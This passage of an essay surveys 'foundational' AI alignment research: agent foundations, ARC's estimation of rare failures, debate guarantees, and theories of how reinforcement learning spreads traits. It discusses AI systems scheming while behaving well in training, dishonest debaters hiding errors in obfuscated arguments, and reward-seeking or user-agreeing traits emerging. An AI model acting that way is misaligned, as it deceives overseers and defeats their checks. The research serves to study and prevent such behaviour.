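Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, find most of OpenAI's write-ups "impenetrable" and say the written proofs often differ significantly from the computer-checked versions. They have little doubt that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, is correct, but they find its written proof mostly incomprehensible. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce computer-checked proofs about sphere packing, the mathematicians already working on such a project decided to throw the code away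 and do the job properly, still with AI's help. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, which added to people's understanding and which other mathematicians have since built on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October papers "the beginning, not the completion".

How much it matters whether people can follow a proof depends on what the theory is for. A developer could use an asymptotic guarantee without following its proof, as long as people understood the statement and its assumptions. Work on embedded agency or natural latents is meant to give people better concepts, and a proof they can't follow does little to help with that.

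### The next two or three years

Resolution's founders say that influencing frontier AI within two or three years poses "immense" challenges. They expect some ideas from agendas with distant goals, such as agent foundations and heuristic arguments, to become useful sooner if researchers apply them to existing language models and combine them with methods such as debate. They do not name these ideas, so it is still only a hope that work on agent foundations will become useful sooner.

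The work on training data in singular learning theory looks closest to helping on that timescale, because researchers have already tried it on a real reward model. Tiling, infra-Bayesianism and natural latents look much further off. But if every group worked only on what could help within three years, nobody would be preparing for the possibility that superintelligence takes ten years or that governments delay it.

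## Does "foundational" still name one kind of research?

"Foundational" now names an aim that several kinds of research share, which is to find reasons to expect an AI system to be safe in situations that nobody has tested. The researchers study different things with different mathematics, and some never use the word "foundational".

MIRI's own label, "agent foundations", was narrower. In a discussion after MIRI's 2020 update, one reader used the term broadly, for any research that seeks a basic understanding of agency, and distinguished this from a narrow sense that covers only the research directions that began with MIRI's agent foundations agenda. A MIRI staff member used it only narrowly, for the problems in that agenda (decision theory, trust in more intelligent successors and uncertainty about logic) and for the puzzles of embedded agency, which mostly overlap with them. MIRI had chosen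 the name partly to separate this work from its 2016 agenda on machine learning. The staff member thought "agency foundations" might have been better, because researchers need to understand the components of agency but almost certainly don't want the first AGI to be an agent in every sense.

Distinguishing the broad and narrow senses of "agent foundations" cleared up a confusion. When MIRI gave up the programme it had begun in 2017, it abandoned an approach to agent foundations in the broad sense but continued work in the narrow sense. The narrow sense is still clear, though it covers little more than the work of Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and their collaborators. What the broad sense should include is much less clear.

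### Five ways to draw the line

"Foundational" could refer to what researchers study, how they work, whether their results depend on how developers build AI, what kind of confidence they want, or whose programme they continue. The table applies each definition to five programmes.

| | Studies ideal agents | Works mainly by proof | Independent of how AI is built | Seeks confidence beyond tested cases | Descends from MIRI's programme |
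|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yes | Partly; much of it is a search for definitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural abstractions | Partly; any minds that model the same world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through Eisenstat |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; also from academic learning theory |
| Singular learning theory | No; trained networks | No; proofs and experiments | Partly; needs a model with adjustable parameters | Yes | No; from statistics |
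| Computational mechanics | Partly; compares an ideal predictor with a network | No; proofs and experiments | Partly; the theory covers any optimal predictor | Partly; so far it mainly explains what networks represent | No; from physics |

A definition based on ideal agents, the traditional subject, fits agent foundations and Kosoy's agenda well. But it also includes a lot of economics and statistics unrelated to alignment, and it leaves out singular learning theory and half of Simplex's work.

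Proof is also a poor test of whether research is foundational. *Embedded Agency* contains hardly any theorems, and Altair's agent structure problem remains a conjecture that lacks a definition. Engineers prove that ordinary software meets its specification, but few people would call that foundational alignment research. A postdoctoral researcher's 2025 taxonomy does group agent foundations with formal verification and probabilistic programming, but those fields share its mathematical style and few of its questions. A proof is also weaker evidence about a researcher than it used to be, now that AI models can prove so much.

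Foundational research used to differ from prosaic alignment in that it didn't depend on how AI is built. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, a ten-year retrospective on Christiano's essay of the same name, Morgan S (2026) describes the prosaic approach as more or less the standard way of thinking in the field. Christiano has also reread his essay, and in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), which announces that he is again running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he calls the essay a good description of AI in 2026. If developers are likely to reach superhuman AI with something like today's methods, theorists have less reason to ignore those methods. One essay on the role of theory argues similarly that theorists used to list the properties an ideal system should have and study whatever satisfied the list, but can now study what happens to actual training methods as data and computing power grow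 without limit.

A definition based on independence would exclude this newer work. It would also include some very practical work, such as Redwood Research's safeguards, which don't depend on any particular theory of how a model became hostile or what kind of network it is.

The easiest definition to apply counts research as foundational if it descends from MIRI, but an outsider learns more from this definition about who worked with whom than about the research. It excludes Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models, the best-known result on a question Garrabrant asked, but includes MIRI's secret software project of 2017 to 2020.

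The remaining way to define the category is by the kind of confidence researchers want. Resolution calls it "a priori confidence", meaning confidence before anyone trains the system. This definition fits the five programmes best, but it also includes many others. Apollo Research, for example, is best known for testing whether AI models scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals of their own. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that tests are now its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Its first priority is now a "Science of Scheming", which studies how trends such as longer training tasks shape behaviour. Apollo wants confidence about cases it has not tested, but it gets much of its evidence from experiments.

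One working definition of foundational research is work on the basic concepts and mathematics of agency, learning and goals that is intended to hold for AI systems more capable than today's. All five programmes meet this definition, but three other lines of work are harder to classify.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC's researchers are theorists who study the kind of neural network that companies already train. ARC expects modern machine-learning methods to produce severely misaligned systems if developers scale them up far enough, and it wants alignment techniques that would still work at that scale. Its agenda is therefore both prosaic, in Christiano's original sense, and highly mathematical.

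One of the problems it addresses is rare failure. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A developer who tests a million random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it happen even once. A mechanistic estimate would instead calculate the probability from the network's weights. In the simplest possible case, a quantity $z$ inside the network follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model fails whenever $z$ exceeds 6. The formula for the bell curve immediately gives

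$$P(z > 6) \approx 10^{-9},$$

without a single test.

In a real network, every layer changes the shape of the distribution. The estimator has to carry a summary of it from layer to layer, including the mean, the variance and further quantities, called cumulants, that describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve. It can't track every correlation, so it treats quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to.

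Number theorists reason this way about primes. A number $n$ near one million is prime with probability about 1 in 13.8. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 cases. They are not quite independent, since $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is. Correcting for this and for similar effects of division by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 1 in 145, close to the true frequency. A proof would have to rule out every other correlation, whereas a heuristic explanation includes the correlations found so far and can be improved when someone finds another.

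ARC's standard for a good method is the "matching sampling principle". The ARC talk *Low probability estimation* describes this as the conjecture that a mechanistic algorithm can match random sampling at estimating anything sampling can estimate. *Heuristic explanations*, Shallow Review's page on the agenda, adds that the estimates should be certifiably at least as accurate as sampling, so the guarantee would hold even in the worst case. For rare failures, ARC hopes to do far better than sampling.

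ARC first tried to estimate how likely small language models were to produce rare outputs. Methods that used the network's internals beat plain sampling, but the most successful one still relied on samples, drawn mostly from inputs likely to cause the rare output. ARC then moved to a simpler problem, using wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, a basic type of neural network) with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows, by proof and experiment, that a method without samples can estimate the average output of these networks with substantially less computation than sampling needs.

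This is an advance towards the principle, but a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Training adds the structure that makes a model both useful and hard to explain. One ARC researcher describes the plan for trained models as a pipeline in which a program would monitor training, detect structure as it forms and use it to improve the estimator. The estimator would then calculate a safety-relevant quantity, such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and training would push that quantity down. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique, praises the framing but calls the random-network work the agenda's one concrete result. It lists several missing pieces, including a way to find the structure, a way to handle real-world inputs, whose distribution nobody can write down, and a mathematically precise definition of a bad output.

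ARC is betting that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It is also betting that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that gradient descent could do both. He gives the second bet less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent. He expects the next few years of work to lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

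A former ARC researcher doubts that the explanations would cover the right things. An explanation has a limited budget, so it has to leave out most of what goes on in a network. If a model is scheming but behaves well in training, an explanation of its good performance may not need to mention the scheming. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the researcher could not see how the method could always include scheming without also explaining countless other things that don't affect performance. Someone at ARC replied that the group's answers to most such questions had become much clearer by 2026, but might not be any more comforting.

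ARC's work resembles agent foundations more than its subject suggests, partly because ARC also spends much of its effort on finding definitions. *Research update* describes an attempt to define what it means for an estimator's errors to be unpredictable. ARC rejected a definition based on accuracy after running into barriers even with a few simple arguments. The underlying problem is also close to the one that logical induction addresses. A network's average output follows from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, but the reasoner needs a good estimate before finishing the calculation.

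Some people who like ARC's ideas still object to the word "foundational". In a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a reader asked for a less ambitious, more collaborative version of the research that would help other researchers check their assumptions about models. The reader did not want ARC to work towards a world in which its direction was "in some sense foundational" for a universal theory of interpretability. Calling research foundational can imply that everyone else will have to build on its results, which is a much bigger claim than calling the results mathematical.

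### Asymptotic guarantees for debate

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge. They supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires.

Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a game like chess within 20 turns, counting both players' moves, with 30 legal moves at each turn. A judge who checked every line of play would have to check $30^{20}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$. Instead, one debater plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game of 20 moves. If White can force a win and both debaters play perfectly, White wins. In the same way, a judge with little time can correctly settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer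 would need an astronomical amount of time.

The weak point is the assumption of perfect play. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they had seen in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that nobody, including that debater, knows which step is wrong.

Suppose a quick mathematical test shows that a 600-digit number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If only one is false, a random challenge has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Here the judge could run the quick test instead. But an AI that knows an answer from long experience may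 have no quick test to show, and it would then lose to an argument that took its opponent almost no effort.

This is consistent with the 2018 result, because a perfect player could factor the number. But it shows that the result implies little about debaters with limited computing power, including every debater anyone could train.

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a far more powerful opponent, if a feasible step-by-step procedure could settle the question. Their result does not help with answers that the honest debater knows only by intuition. Two years later the same researchers proposed prover–estimator debate to deal with obfuscation directly. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities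 as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

The estimator no longer has to find the false step. Suppose the prover's argument needs a thousand subclaims to be true, and the estimator gives each of them a probability of 99.5 per cent. The prover doesn't know which subclaim is false either, so it can't easily show that any of these probabilities is wrong. If the subclaims count as independent, the probability that they are all true is only

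$$0.995^{1000} \approx 0.007,$$

so the argument fails without anyone having located the mistake.

A true conclusion that depends on a thousand such steps would fail in the same way. The theorem therefore assumes "stability", which means that the honest side must have an argument whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its subclaims change a little. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. Scientific arguments are often stable because they rest on several independent lines of evidence, but long mathematical proofs are usually not. No one yet knows how many of the questions that matter for safety have stable arguments.

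Even a perfect debate theorem would be only one part of the case for trusting a system. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched such a case in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their case depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. Debate theory mainly supports the second claim. The first would need a guarantee that training works, and Resolution notes that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks.

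Debate did not develop from MIRI's programme, and its theorems are about players in a game rather than what an agent is. But debate researchers try to establish in advance when a training method would be safe for systems more capable than their judges. Excluding debate from foundational research would therefore be hard to defend except on historical grounds.

### Theory without the label

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) presents a mathematical theory of how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits. Van der Weij and colleagues, a group with members from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want these measurements to settle arguments about misaligned traits that have so far been mostly verbal. The framework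 predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model, explains why variety might matter. The model resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts in which it reasons about how to get reward, and let $s_R$ and $s_D$ be its success rates with such reasoning and with a direct approach to the task. In its simplest form, the equation is

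$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_R - s_D.$$

Suppose a model starts by reasoning about reward once in a thousand attempts, and this raises its success rate by 0.1. Such reasoning takes about 69 units of time to appear in half of all attempts. If the direct approach becomes equally good before then, the growth stops and reward-seeking stays rare. Now suppose the model trains on ten environments at once, and the habit of thinking about reward carries over completely between them. All ten reinforce the habit, so it reaches half of all attempts in only about 7 units of time, while the direct skills, if they don't carry over, improve no faster than before. In the post's simulations, enough variety in environments could make up for a very low starting share of reward reasoning. The post warns that its mathematical model makes strong and unrealistic assumptions, and treats the effect of variety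 as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reached a related theory at Cambridge. They derived the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that anyone can judge from the text alone, such as agreeing with the user, it becomes

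$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is how strongly one answer shows it, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If half of a model's answers show the trait, and a step makes those 10 per cent more likely and the others 10 per cent less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The trait can rise even if the reward does not measure it directly, as long as answers with the trait tend to receive higher rewards.

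Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then measured how far wrong hints swayed the model, and the equation closely accounted for the changes during training. The Price equation is true by definition, which makes this agreement less impressive. The researchers obtained $\omega$ by comparing the model before and after each step, so they were describing what training had done, not predicting what it would do. Such descriptions could still help developers notice an unwanted trait as it spreads. The prediction about varied training could more easily be wrong, and it would be more valuable if it held for large models.

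Singular learning theory's susceptibilities are also covariances, but they are taken across nearby settings of the weights, whereas the Price equation's covariance is taken across a model's answers. Singular learning theory and the study of reinforcement learning dynamics both develop mathematics about how training shapes a system, and both are meant to inform us about future models, so they are equally foundational by the working definition. If people call only one of them foundational, it is probably because of the researchers and other work associated with it.

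### How maps of the field classify theory

People who map alignment research disagree about how to classify these programmes. The table compares Shallow Review's 2025 survey with the research areas Resolution listed in 2026.

| Programme | Shallow Review | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Theory | Game theory |
| Natural abstractions | Theory | Not listed by name |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | Not listed by name |
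| Singular learning theory | Interpretability | Learning theory |
| Computational mechanics | Interpretability | Learning theory |
| Heuristic explanations | Theory | A separate area |
| Debate | "Make AI solve it"; its guarantees under theory | Scalable oversight |

Shallow Review describes theory as the development of "a principled scientific understanding" that will help people understand and control current and future AI systems. Singular learning theory fits that description as well as anything listed under theory, but the editors place it under interpretability because its tools help researchers look inside a network and follow how it forms. They group research mainly by the kind of solution it offers and acknowledge that the same work can belong in several categories.

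Resolution groups research more by the mathematics it uses, because it wants to hire people who can help with each other's problems. This also produces some odd groupings, since only one of the first three projects of its agent foundations team, the one on game theory, fits that label easily.

The two surveys classify research differently because they serve different purposes, and neither is wrong. But "theory" covers different people in each, so their counts of theory researchers aren't directly comparable.

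### One field or several?

One argument for seeing a single field is that its programmes share a motive. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 per cent, and he thinks the methods would tend to fail together. Many attempts to shape what models learn could fail if very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set it up. Many monitoring methods could fail once people can't recognise harmful behaviour even when someone points it out. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want methods that work on a different basis, which all the programmes in this field try to provide.

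There are also technical connections, such as those between logical induction and Appel and Kosoy's prediction market, between natural latents and condensation, and between singular learning theory and regret. Resolution reports that work on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory, which people from other areas may be able to prove.

The case for calling foundational research an assortment is that these connections are few and mostly link closely related work. A fatal error in Watanabe's free energy formula would not affect Demski's theorem about trust or the guarantees for debate. The programmes also have different criteria for success. Kosoy wants a definition of an aligned agent and an algorithm that provably satisfies it. ARC wants to know the probability that a particular network fails, and Timaeus wants to know which training data to change. Wu and colleagues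 trace the question of mechanistic estimation to three earlier works, all by ARC's own researchers. That is only one passage in one paper, but it fits the general pattern of small groups that build mainly on their own results.

Current evidence suggests that "foundational" names an assortment of research areas rather than one kind of research. Their shared aim explains why the same funders and conferences support them. Resolution's plan depends on connecting these areas more closely, and the clearest sign of success would be a result in one area that another needs, such as a proof that ordinary training reaches the honest strategies that debate requires.

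### What the label changes for funders and newcomers

A funder who treats foundational research as one field may conclude that Resolution's grant already funds it sufficiently, although the grant did much less for infra-Bayesianism or natural latents than for singular learning theory. A funder who defines the field as the study of ideal agents would overlook ARC and Apollo. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project took a broad view and helped fund Wu and colleagues' work on random networks.

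The label also affects how funders interpret failure. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. If the programmes are separate, that failure would be little evidence about tiling or debate.

Separate programmes are also a better investment than they look one by one. If five programmes each have a 10 per cent chance of success and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

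$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If all five programmes depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 10 per cent. The true figure must lie between the two estimates, because the programmes share some risks. For example, superintelligence could arrive before any of them is ready, or developers could ignore the results.

The word "foundational" gives a newcomer almost no guidance about what to learn. Agent foundations requires logic and decision theory, singular learning theory requires statistics, some algebraic geometry and a willingness to train networks, and debate requires complexity theory. The pace of feedback differs just as much. Someone who studies small transformers can often test a prediction within days, while someone in agent foundations may spend months on a definition that does not work. A newcomer will learn more by asking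 a group what result it hopes to have in two years, and what would make it give up, than by asking whether its work is foundational.
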